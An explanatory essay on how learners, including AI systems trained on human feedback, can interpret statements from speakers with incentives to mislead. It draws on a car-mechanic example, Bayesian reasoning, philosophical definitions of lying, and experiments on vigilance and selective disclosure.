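# How learning systems should interpret what people tell them when people may gain by misleading

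## Statements as evidence and as moves

A mechanic inspects a customer's car and tells her, "Your brakes need replacing." She cannot see the brake pads and would not know what to look for if she could. She has only his word to go on when deciding whether to believe him and pay, and he earns money if she believes him.

Any system that learns from people is in her position. The *learner* is whoever hears a statement, updates its beliefs and acts, and the *speaker* is the person who makes it. Game theorists call them the receiver and the sender. A learner can treat the mechanic's sentence as evidence about the brakes, like a gauge reading. It can also treat the sentence as a move, something the mechanic chose to say given what he knew and what he stood to gain. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied how to read statements as moves and when doing so is worth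 the effort.

### From the brakes to the sentence

The mechanic first forms a belief about whether the brake pads are worn. That belief, together with what he wants, then determines what he tells the customer. Accuracy is how reliably his beliefs match the condition of the pads, and honesty is whether he says what he believes. A failure at either step can lead him to say the same thing, so the customer can't tell from his words alone which one occurred.

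Lawyers reason along this chain when they deal with hearsay, the out-of-court statements that courts in the Anglo-American tradition normally exclude. Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, describes the listener as inferring the speaker's belief from the utterance, and then an external fact from the belief. The first inference can fail because of ambiguity or insincerity, and the second because of faulty perception or bad memory. The same analysis applies to actions. In 1971 James Schlesinger, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site of a nuclear test in Alaska. Tribe points out that an observer who might conclude from the trip that the test was safe would be relying on Schlesinger's own belief that it was, and that he was apparently trying to calm public fears, so the trip may not have shown what he believed.

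The blog post *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) describes three ways testimony can fail, drawn from the evidence scholar David Schum. A witness may not believe what he says, which is a failure of veracity. He may believe it without evidence from his senses, for instance because he badly wants it to be true, which is a failure of objectivity and includes self-deception. Or his senses may have misled him. The post also takes from Schum the rule that testimony is only as strong as its weakest link. That rule correctly sets an upper limit, but most testimony is weaker than its weakest link. If two independent links each hold nine times in ten, the chain fails almost one time in five.

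### How much the sentence is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating beliefs on evidence. It multiplies the probability of each possible state before the evidence (the *prior*) by the probability of the evidence if that state held. Each state's new probability (the *posterior*) is its product divided by the sum of the products for all states.

Suppose 20 in every 100 cars like the customer's have worn brakes, a prior of 0.2. An honest and competent mechanic recommends replacement for 19 of the 20 worn ones (95%) and, by mistake, for 4 of the 80 sound ones (5%). Of the 23 customers who are told to replace their brakes, 19 have worn ones, so the posterior is 19/23, or about 0.83.

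A second mechanic wants the repair fee and recommends replacement for 98% of worn brakes and 70% of sound ones. A third ignores the fee but has come to see wear where there is none, and sincerely recommends replacement for 95% of worn brakes and 60% of sound ones.

| Mechanic | Says "replace" if worn | Says "replace" if sound | Chance of wear after "replace" | Chance of wear after "they're fine" |
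|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 95% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Profit-seeking | 98% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Sincere, sees wear everywhere | 95% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The profit-seeking mechanic catches more worn brakes than anyone else, but his advice to replace them is only weak evidence that they are worn. The customer should update on the ratio between the two "replace" columns, which is 19 to 1 for the honest mechanic and 1.4 to 1 for the profit-seeking one. When the profit-seeking mechanic says the brakes are fine, the customer can be almost as reassured as if the honest mechanic had said it, because he would have gained by saying the opposite. A customer who ignored him entirely would lose that information.

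The profit-seeking mechanic and the sincere one say the same thing and deserve nearly the same trust, but only the profit-seeker is dishonest. His percentages come out exactly if he judges brakes correctly 93.75% of the time and recommends new ones 68% of the time when he judges them sound. He judges brakes about as well as the honest mechanic, but information is lost between what he believes and what he says. With the sincere mechanic, it is lost earlier, between the condition of the brakes and what he believes.

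Even if the posterior is nearly the same, a learner should care which step failed, especially when conditions may change. In a footnote, Tribe considers an "uncompromising behaviorist" who would ignore minds and count how often the fact accompanies the utterance. With a long record and stable conditions, counting would serve the customer well enough. Tribe answers that the frequency may itself depend on the speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie, so knowing about these can change the estimate. If the profit-seeking mechanic moves to a fixed salary, he has no reason to shade his reports. His false alarms then fall from 70% to about 6%, and the posterior after he says "replace" is 0.79. The same salary wouldn't change the reports of the mechanic who sees wear everywhere, at least if his belief never depended on the fee. He needs a gauge for measuring pads, which would barely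 improve the profit-seeker's reports.

A *literal reading* updates as if the speaker reported what they observed. A customer who reads literally and assumes mechanics are generally competent arrives at 0.83 regardless of who is speaking. A *strategic reading* updates on the fact that a speaker with these beliefs and incentives chose to say this, and arrives at 0.26 for the profit-seeker. Both readings use Bayes' rule, but they are based on different explanations of why the speaker made the statement. The strategic reading also requires an estimate of the speaker's motives. A formal model can supply one, but the estimate can be wrong, and a customer who applies 0.26 to the honest mechanic may drive away on bad brakes.

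### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

A *lie* is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) formalizes this definition. The world is in one of several possible states, and each message with an accepted meaning corresponds to a set of them. For example, "the pads are under three millimetres" corresponds to all the states in which the pads are that thin. A message is true if its set contains the actual state, the whole truth if the set contains only that state, and a lie if the set excludes it. In the basic model the speaker knows the state, so he believes a message is false exactly when it is. If he knows the state only imperfectly, one can judge his statement against what he observed.

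This definition doesn't depend on how the listener interprets the message or on what the speaker hoped to achieve, though some philosophers think it should include intent to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay in support of leaving intent out. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive, and asked people which stories contained lies. All three features mattered, but the four stories most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

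A lie can be accurate if the liar is mistaken about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes this is untrue, but the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied, but his statement was accurate because his mistake about where his comrade was cancelled out his dishonesty about what he believed.

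A *misleading truth* is harder for a learner to catch. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, so she has not lied, but she also went on a date with him the night before. A mechanic does the same thing when he looks at a sound set of brake pads and remarks that he has seen brakes fail without warning. A learner that checked only for false sentences would accept both statements.

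*Deception* is causing a false belief in the listener to one's own advantage, with or without a lie. It does not even require words: the encyclopedia mentions Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Sobel's formal definition drops the advantage and compares the message with what else the speaker could have said. Message *m* is deceptive if some other message *n* would have left the listener closer to the truth, in the sense that

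μ(· | *m*) = *p* μ(· | *n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ, with 0 ≤ *p* < 1.

Here μ(· | *m*) stands for the listener's beliefs after hearing *m*, and ρ is some set of beliefs that assigns the true state zero probability. The definition also requires the listener to give the true state some probability after hearing *n*. Suppose the brakes are sound and the profit-seeking mechanic knows it. If he says "replace", a customer who reads him strategically gives soundness a probability of 0.74. If he had said "they're fine", she would have given it 0.98. The equation holds with *p* at about 0.75 and ρ putting all probability on "worn", so he has deceived her.

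This result is strange in that the customer made no mistake. Her 0.26 is exactly the share of people with worn brakes among those who hear that sentence from him. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes on this point, prefer to call a listener deceived only when her beliefs do not fit the speaker's actual habits. By that definition, only the customer who takes the mechanic literally is deceived. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the distinction is useful. The narrower definition covers harm that a listener can avoid by interpreting statements strategically. Sobel's also includes the harm that remains when she does, since even a customer who knows the mechanic's habits perfectly cannot tell which of his recommendations are false.

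Lies don't always deceive, either. Sobel's examples are sellers who inflate their claims and referees who overpraise job candidates, which is sometimes called puffery. The audience expects the exaggeration and discounts it. A true statement can also deceive a listener who is too suspicious. In an old joke retold in the encyclopedia, Pavel says on a train from Moscow that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel is really going to Pinsk and said so only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk. Trofim sees through the trick, but a listener who reasoned one step less would have distrusted the true statement and wrongly believed that Pavel was going to Minsk.

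A *sincere error* is a false statement that the speaker believes. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi tells Paul that there is no philosophy talk on Friday, wrongly believing this to be true. Some philosophers would say that she has deceived him by mistake, while many others hold that deception has to be intentional. A speaker with no belief either way is harder to classify. Michael knows nothing about the condition of a bridge but persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. A mechanic who recommends new brake pads without taking the wheels off is in a similar position. He does not believe his statement is false, so he has not lied, but he does not believe it is true either, so it is not a sincere error. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition counts such a speaker as a deceiver, because it requires only that he not believe what he gets the other person to believe.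 The customer's estimate should stay at 0.2, because the mechanic's recommendation cannot depend on the state of her pads.

*Self-deception* is a false belief that someone holds because holding it serves them, not because the evidence supports it. Sobel's framework can accommodate it by treating the listener as a later version of the speaker, with different preferences. Outsiders find it harder to distinguish from ordinary sincere error than from anything else. Two mechanics might both condemn 60% of sound brakes and both mean it. One learned the trade on mountain buses, where pads wore out fast. The other began to notice wear when his garage introduced a commission. On any given day they believe and say the same things, but they differ in whether the belief would fade if the commission went away. Experiments are needed to find out how often people deceive themselves like this.

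### The mechanic and the customer as players

Game theory has terms for how each side responds to the other. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and in a game it depends on everyone's choices. Suppose new brakes cost the customer 300 and driving on worn ones costs her 1,000 on average. Replacing her brakes is worthwhile if the chance that they are worn is above 0.3, so she should agree when the honest mechanic recommends it and decline when either of the other two does.

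A *best response* is the choice that does best for a player, given what the others do. If customers pay whenever a mechanic recommends new brakes, the best response of a mechanic who cares only about fees is to recommend them to everybody. The customers' best response is then to ignore the recommendation, since it no longer depends on the state of their brakes. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, each a best response to the others. Trusting customers and a mechanic who recommends brakes to everybody are not in equilibrium, because the customers would do better to ignore him. If they do ignore him and he keeps recommending brakes to everybody, they are in equilibrium, even though both sides would gain if he could make himself believed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that an equilibrium is a consistency condition and does not imply that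 anyone will reach it. A real garage may therefore have trusting customers for years.

In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same payoff. A bus company and its own mechanic come close to this if both want safe buses and no wasted brake pads. The mechanic then has nothing to gain by misleading the company, though he can still be wrong. Most dealings between speakers and learners fall between this case and outright opposition. For example, even a mechanic who seeks profit would rather his customer did not crash.

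### Instructions, advice and labels

AI systems now rely heavily on what people tell them, starting with instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from the company, developers and users conflict. Anthropic likewise names itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users as the "principals" whom its model Claude serves. Such a ranking settles whose instructions prevail, but not whether to believe a user who says she is a nurse or a supplier who recommends his own product, which is the same question the customer has about the mechanic.

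Training labels raise this problem too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that earlier work on RLHF with conflicting preferences assumed truthful feedback. It also cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF in effect combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Voters can gain by misreporting under this rule. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that annotators become strategic agents once they understand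 how the system combines their answers. These arguments show that annotators can gain by misreporting, but not how many do it.

People may also be less scrupulous with machines. The traditional philosophical definition requires a lie to be addressed to a person, so one cannot lie to something one takes to be a robot, although one can lie to a bank through its cash machine. Sobel's definition allows for lies to machines. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports a 2022 finding that people are more likely to behave dishonestly with a machine than with a human, whether or not the machine has human-like features, and that people who intend to cheat tend to prefer dealing with machines. The share of participants who lied as much as they could ranged from 2.5% in one experiment to around 20% in another. The paper also raises the possibility that people cheat less when they expect a machine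 to be good at checking what they say.

An engineer could use labelled examples of lies to train the learner to discount similar statements. The essay *Normative assumptions*, which is about learning human values from what people say, objects that the labels are human answers too, so the learner still relies on what people tell it. This objection has limited force in a garage, where someone can take the wheel off and measure the brake pad. It has much more when a person is describing her values, because nobody can measure those directly.

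## Weighing a statement by the speaker's motives

The customer in the garage could discount the profit-seeking mechanic's advice because she knew how often he recommends new brakes when the pads are worn and when they are sound. Customers rarely know this, but they are more likely to know roughly what a mechanic earns from a repair and how much he cares about them. A customer who also has a model of how he chooses his words can use it to work out those frequencies. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) built such a model in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. They studied *vigilance*, which means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives, and concentrated on motives because earlier research had mostly dealt with competence.

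### Listeners who reason about speakers

The model grew out of the rational speech act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 to explain how listeners get more from a sentence than its literal meaning. The framework starts with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out whatever the words exclude. A speaker chooses words by predicting their effect on this listener. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the situation in which a speaker would have chosen those words.

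Suppose someone's pet is equally likely to be a dog or an elephant, and the owner can say "my pet barks" or "my pet is a mammal". A literal listener who hears "mammal" gives each animal a probability of one half, and one who hears "barks" is sure the pet is a dog. If owners choose among true sentences in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then give the right animal, a dog owner says "barks" two times in three and "mammal" one time in three. An elephant owner can only say "mammal". A pragmatic listener who hears "mammal" therefore gives the elephant a probability of 0.75, since a dog owner would probably have said something more useful.

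This inference depends on the owner wanting to be understood. Researchers using the framework have mostly assumed that speakers are fully cooperative, while those modeling deception have assumed that speakers are purely adversarial. Oktar and colleagues allow for speakers anywhere between these extremes.

### From motives to a probability

Suppose the customer has agreed to buy new brake pads and has to choose between brand A and brand B. One is better for her car. The mechanic knows which, but she thinks each is equally likely. The better brand is worth 1 to her and the other 0.

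The model first describes what the mechanic wants. If she takes action *a*, here buying one of the brands, he values the result at

λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a).

R_L is the listener's reward and R_S is the speaker's. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's *benevolence*. At 0 the speaker cares only about his own reward, and at 1 only about the listener's.

He then chooses what to say. He imagines a naive listener who acts on his words, and he says *u* with a probability proportional to

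exp{β · Σₐ [λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)] · π(a | u)}.

Here π(a | u) is the probability that the naive listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, so the sum is the value the speaker expects from saying *u*. This rule, called a softmax, makes more valuable sentences more likely, and β controls how strongly. When β is 0 he speaks at random, and when it is very large he almost always says whatever serves him best.

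Let β be 4, and suppose the naive listener always takes the advice. A fairly selfish mechanic, with λ = 0.2, earns no commission on either brand. If A is better, recommending A is worth 0.2 to him and recommending B is worth nothing, so he recommends A with probability e^0.8/(e^0.8 + 1), or 0.69. If B is better, he recommends A with probability 0.31.

Finally, the vigilant customer considers how likely the mechanic was to say "A" in each case. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 0.69/(0.69 + 0.31) = 0.69. For a benevolent mechanic, with λ = 0.8, the same steps give 0.96.

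Now suppose a manufacturer pays the mechanic a commission worth 1 for each sale of A. If A is better, the selfish mechanic recommends it 98% of the time. If B is better, recommending A is still worth 0.8 to him and recommending B only 0.2, so he recommends A 92% of the time. His recommendation hardly depends on which pads are better, so when he recommends A, the customer's probability that A is better falls to 0.52. The benevolent mechanic recommends A only 8% of the time when B is better, so the probability after his recommendation stays at 0.92.

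| What the mechanic earns | Chance that A is better after a selfish mechanic recommends it | Chance that A is better after a benevolent mechanic recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1 if she buys A | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 1 if she buys the better brand | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 if she buys the worse brand | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If the mechanic earns money only when his customer does well, their rewards are the same, and how selfish he is (λ) makes no difference. A selfish mechanic with that contract gives better advice than a benevolent one with no contract. If a selfish mechanic instead earns money only when she does badly, his recommendation of A is a good reason for her to buy B.

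The drop from 0.69 to 0.52 is an example of *explaining away*. Two things could have led the mechanic to recommend A, its quality and the commission, and learning that one of them is present makes the other less probable. Suppose the customer knows he is selfish but thinks there is an even chance that he earns a commission on A. After he recommends it, she gives A a probability of 0.58. That probability falls to 0.52 if she then learns that he earns the commission, and rises to 0.69 if she learns that he does not. If she had learned of the commission before he spoke, she would have stayed at 0.5, because the commission by itself is no evidence about the pads.

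Advice is more credible when it goes against the speaker's commission. If the selfish mechanic recommends B even though he would have earned a commission on A, she should give B a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.69 when he had no commission to lose.

The effect of a commission also depends on the mechanic's benevolence. If B is better, a mechanic with a commission of *c* on A is indifferent between recommending A and B when (1 − λ)c = λ. The selfish mechanic reaches that point at a commission of 0.25, and the benevolent one at 4, which is sixteen times as much.

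In the table, a selfish mechanic with no commission recommends the worse brand 31% of the time, which looks wrong because he has no reason to mislead anyone. The model contains no preference for honesty, so a speaker who cares little about the outcome speaks almost at random. Most people with nothing at stake would probably say which brand is better, so a learner that used the model unchanged would be too suspicious of indifferent speakers.

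### What people do with incentives

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 people, who imagined that someone had recommended a credit card to them. Participants trusted the recommendation more when they thought the adviser cared about them. When the adviser was a stranger who stood to earn a large bonus, participants' ratings fell below neutral. The model cannot produce this result if the bonus is unrelated to the card's quality, because selfish advice is then at worst worthless. It can produce the result if people suspect that issuers pay more to promote bad cards, a case similar to the last row of the table.

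The same three researchers ran two larger experiments for *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The first had 626 participants in the United States, who each read about a credit card, a house or a prescription. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the sixteen combinations, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. The stories about houses and prescriptions also combined four advisers with four incentives.

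Participants also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each incentive was. The researchers used these ratings as λ and R_S, and fitted three further parameters to the data. They compared the model's average prediction with the average human answer in each of the sixteen conditions. The correlations were 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. Individual answers were noisier, with an average correlation of 0.60.

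A much simpler rule did about as well, which makes these correlations less impressive. It predicts trust in an adviser from their benevolence minus their incentive. The rule explained 31.9% of the variation in the answers, against 31.7% for the full model, and had no parameters to fit. The full model better predicted how much less a bonus mattered when the adviser receiving it was benevolent, but the first experiment could not settle whether people were reasoning about speakers or just subtracting.

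The second experiment, with 555 participants, distinguished the subtraction rule from the full model by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. In one story, the adviser and the new cardholder now split the referral bonus. In another, houses that had to sell quickly carried both high commissions and steep discounts. In the third, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The subtraction rule still predicts that bigger incentives lower trust, but participants' trust ratings rose with the incentives. The full model's predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.96 in all three stories, while the subtraction rule's correlations were −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49.

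The researchers acknowledge that a rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have fitted the second experiment. They reply that no single rule of this kind fits both experiments, because the incentive has to count against the adviser in the first and in the adviser's favour in the second. People might still switch between simple rules, but they would need some understanding of the situation to know which one to use.

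Another weakness of the second experiment is that half of a larger bonus goes to the new cardholder, which makes the card a better choice whoever recommends it. Someone who learned about a high commission on a discounted house could also conclude that the house was a bargain before hearing from any agent. The model covers such cases because the speaker's reward can be direct evidence about the listener's. The higher ratings therefore show that people use the link between the rewards, but not how much of the increase came from trusting the adviser more. In the brake pad example, the whole increase comes from greater trust, because the contract pays for the better brand, whichever that is.

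The researchers also explained the link to the participants, tested them on it, corrected them, and excluded 83 people who still had not understood. The results show that Americans who answer online surveys can reason this way about imaginary advisers once someone has pointed out the incentives, but not that a customer in a garage would think to ask about the commission.

### True statements chosen for effect

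In these experiments the adviser gives an opinion, which can be false. Speakers can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell, as Mary did when John asked about Valentino. In a randomized experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*).

A vigilant listener can still learn from a speaker with a motive to mislead by considering what else the speaker could have said. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may come to think the defendant is less likely to be guilty, even though the testimony points slightly towards guilt. The juror reasons that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

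Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, added persuasion to the rational speech act framework. Their speaker values an utterance *u* at

ln P₀(w | u) + b · ln P₀(w* | u).

P₀ is the literal listener's belief after hearing *u*, *w* is the true state, and *w** is the state the speaker wants the listener to believe in. The first term rewards informing, and the second, weighted by *b*, rewards persuading. Unlike the mechanic, who cares about what the listener buys, this speaker cares about what she believes and has some attachment to the truth.

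To test the model, they invented a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge decides it is longer, and the other wins if the judge decides it is shorter. Each contestant shows the judge one stick, and the judge knows which answer each one wants. Every stick is true evidence, so only the persuasive term matters. When *b* is 0, a contestant picks a stick at random. As *b* grows, the contestant who wants "longer" becomes more likely to show the longest stick.

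Suppose that contestant shows a six-inch stick, and that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number from one to nine inches long. If he picked it at random, the chance that his five sticks average more than five inches is 0.54. If it is his longest, the chance is below 0.03, because the other four would all have to be close to six inches.

Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick from an example set a contestant would show, then had them act as judges. Two thirds expected the strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak stick, their answers averaged 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The others, who expected a contestant to hold something back, averaged 50.1.

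Other theories can explain why weak evidence backfires. In one, people compare each piece of evidence with a minimum standard and count anything below it as evidence against. But that theory does not explain why the effect should depend on what people expect from the speaker. The difference between the two groups therefore supports the social explanation better than the formal comparison of models does. In that comparison, the best social model scored −16.4 and the best rival −13.3 (lower is better), but each score had a standard error of about 9. The researchers did not assign people their expectations, however, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as attention. Even those who expected the strongest stick reacted far less than they should have if they had been sure of it.

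The same reasoning applies to more elaborate selection. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Suppose three of ten patients improved, and the investigator could say "most improved", "some improved" or "most did not improve". He says "some improved".

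A credulous listener assumes that he is trying to inform her. He would have said "most improved" if six or more had, and "most did not" if four or fewer had, so she concludes that exactly five improved. A vigilant listener knows that he wants to sell the drug and would avoid saying "most did not" whenever he could, so she infers nothing from his not saying it. But he would certainly have said "most improved" if it were true, so she concludes that between one and five improved. If every number was equally likely beforehand, her average estimate is three.

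If the investigator had been trying to inform her, the credulous listener would have learned the exact answer, while the vigilant one would have learned only a range. Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade, while vigilant listeners got closer to the truth even with purely persuasive speakers, though more slowly. How vigilant a learner should be therefore depends on how many of its speakers are trying to persuade it.

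People seem to manage part of this. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a game with balls drawn from an urn. The urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In a yellow urn, 10% were marked A, 20% B, 25% C and 45% D. A sender saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls from it, and could show one or three of them to a receiver. The receiver earned more for guessing the colour accurately, and the sender earned more when the receiver thought red was more likely. Senders could not invent balls, and everyone knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

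If the sender draws only one ball, an A, and shows it, the chance that the urn is red is 0.82. If the sender picked the A as the best of ten balls, the chance is only 0.60. With fifty balls, an A is almost no evidence, because nearly every sender has one to show. A single B drawn at random slightly favours red, but a B that is the best of ten means the urn is almost certainly yellow, which is another example of the weak evidence effect.

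Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but in every version they were still too optimistic about red. Their errors were about as large when a sender withheld evidence as when a sender selected it, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. A rule requiring senders to show as many balls as they were allowed would have achieved little, because those with ten or fifty to choose from already showed almost the full number.

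Farina and colleagues call a minority of senders "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, against their own interest. They have a preference for honesty, which Oktar and colleagues' model leaves out. A listener who assumes that everyone is trying to persuade will ignore some of the information these senders reveal.

Other experiments suggest that people reason better about some kinds of speaker than others. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess the size and position of a rectangle using clues from four types of provider. They found limits to how well people reason about random and deliberately misleading clues. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents fall for malicious advice, cites a follow-up by Fang's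 group in which listeners were not vigilant enough towards speakers who exploited their inferences.

Giving too many arguments for a claim can also arouse suspicion. Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh have modelled listeners who hear more reasons for a claim than it seems to need. They may infer that the speaker expected them to disagree, and trust the claim less. A learner that counted every extra argument in a claim's favour would miss this effect.

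### When the model's assumptions fail

So far the customer has known the mechanic's commission and how selfish he is. When she does not, Oktar and colleagues' model has her average over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. If she knows about the commission on A but thinks the mechanic is equally likely to be selfish or benevolent, she gives A a probability of 0.66 after he recommends it. His recommendation also raises her probability that he is selfish from 0.5 to 0.64, because a selfish mechanic was more likely to recommend the brand that pays him a commission.

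Averaging works only as well as the beliefs that go into it, and more advice may not correct them. In the last row of the table, the mechanic earns money if the customer buys the worse brand. A benevolent mechanic who knows that A is better recommends A 92% of the time, and so does a selfish one who knows that B is better. Even a thousand such recommendations from the same mechanic would fit both explanations equally well. A customer who began 80% sure that he was benevolent ends up 80% sure that A is better, and one who began 80% sure that he was selfish ends up 80% sure that B is better.

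Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, proved that listeners who are unsure about the speaker's type can still disagree after infinitely many messages. In their game, the bad type sends the messages that a good type would send if the facts were different. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths suggest, though their experiments did not test it, that something similar contributes to political polarization, because partisans who assume that the other side is selfish will draw different conclusions from the same testimony.

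Speakers can also manipulate the listener's beliefs about their motives. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) describes a listener who knows which false claims a speaker might make in each situation, and can therefore work back from a claim to the situations that could have produced it. The paper also considers speakers who, like some con artists, give the listener a false account of how they distort the truth. A vigilant listener who accepts that account can end up worse off than one who relied on her prior belief. Someone weighing a mechanic's advice therefore needs evidence about his pay from a source other than the mechanic.

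This approach also assumes that the speaker expects a naive listener. A selfish mechanic who profits from a customer's mistakes recommends A when B is better because he thinks she will buy A. If he realizes that she will do the opposite of what he says, he should recommend B, and she should then stop doing the opposite. The rational speech act framework ends this regress after a fixed number of steps, usually with a listener who reasons about a speaker who imagines a literal listener, but nothing in the framework shows that this is the right place to stop.

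Barnett and colleagues discuss how a more sophisticated contestant in the Stick Contest might hide his longest stick to look neutral if the judge is unsure which side he is on. Some participants who did not expect the strongest stick may have reasoned this way. A listener who took such a contestant for a simple persuader would misread him.

The best defence of the usual stopping point is that many listeners are rather naive. The receivers in Farina and colleagues' game were too optimistic even after fifteen rounds of practice, so a sender who expected some credulity would have been right. People can also adjust how much reasoning they attribute to a speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg gave people ambiguous messages from children and from adults, and found that their interpretations depended on how well they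 thought the speaker could reason. A learner could treat the speaker's depth of reasoning as one more unknown to average over. But when speakers fully anticipate vigilance, the customer needs an equilibrium analysis.

The model also assumes that the speaker knows which option is better. This was easy to accept in the credit card story because the adviser claimed to have done a lot of research. The model can easily be extended to include mistakes. If the mechanic is unknowingly wrong about the pads one time in five, the probability that the recommendation is right falls from 0.98 to 0.79, and no incentive can raise it above 0.8.

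Bad advice caused by mistakes can look like bad advice caused by selfishness until the adviser's pay changes. With no commission, advice from a benevolent mechanic who is wrong 30% of the time is worth 0.68, and advice from a selfish mechanic who is never wrong is worth 0.69. If both earn money only when the customer gets the better brand, the value of the selfish mechanic's advice rises to 0.98, while the value of the benevolent mechanic's advice rises only to 0.69.

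## When the speaker and the learner want the same outcome

If a mechanic earns money only when his customer does well, he has no motive to mislead her, so she can often sensibly take him at his word. But people who share a goal with their listener still choose their words for their effect on her, and the most helpful thing to say is sometimes false. A listener can also read too much into a friendly remark and end up worse informed than if she had taken it at face value.

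### Assistance games

Researchers in AI have mostly studied this situation with a person who is showing or telling a machine what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as a game between a person and a robot. The person has a goal, written θ, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal. At every step both of them act, and both receive the same reward,

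R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where *s* is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the person's action and the robot's. This is a common-payoff game in which only one player knows what the payoffs are. Nobody has to tell the person to teach or the robot to learn, because each of them gains by doing so.

Such games are now usually called *assistance games*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces them to Hadfield-Menell's group and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, so they left out her reasons to teach it. Most early studies allowed for about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals.

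### When honesty is the best response

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, asked whether the person in an assistance game could ever gain by lying. In one of their examples, an employee of an online shop handles refunds with an AI assistant. She first tells the assistant which options she prefers, and it estimates from her answers how much she values each. A customer then complains about a faulty product. The employee would normally refund the money at once, but the assistant considers having the customer send the product back for inspection instead. It can go ahead with the inspection, let the refund stand or let her decide.

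They prove that she can never do better than to send an honest message if the assistant believes her and wants what she wants. If the assistant lets her decide, what she told it earlier makes no difference. If it acts alone, it picks whichever option it thinks she values more, so a lie that makes it rank the two options wrongly gets her the one she values less.

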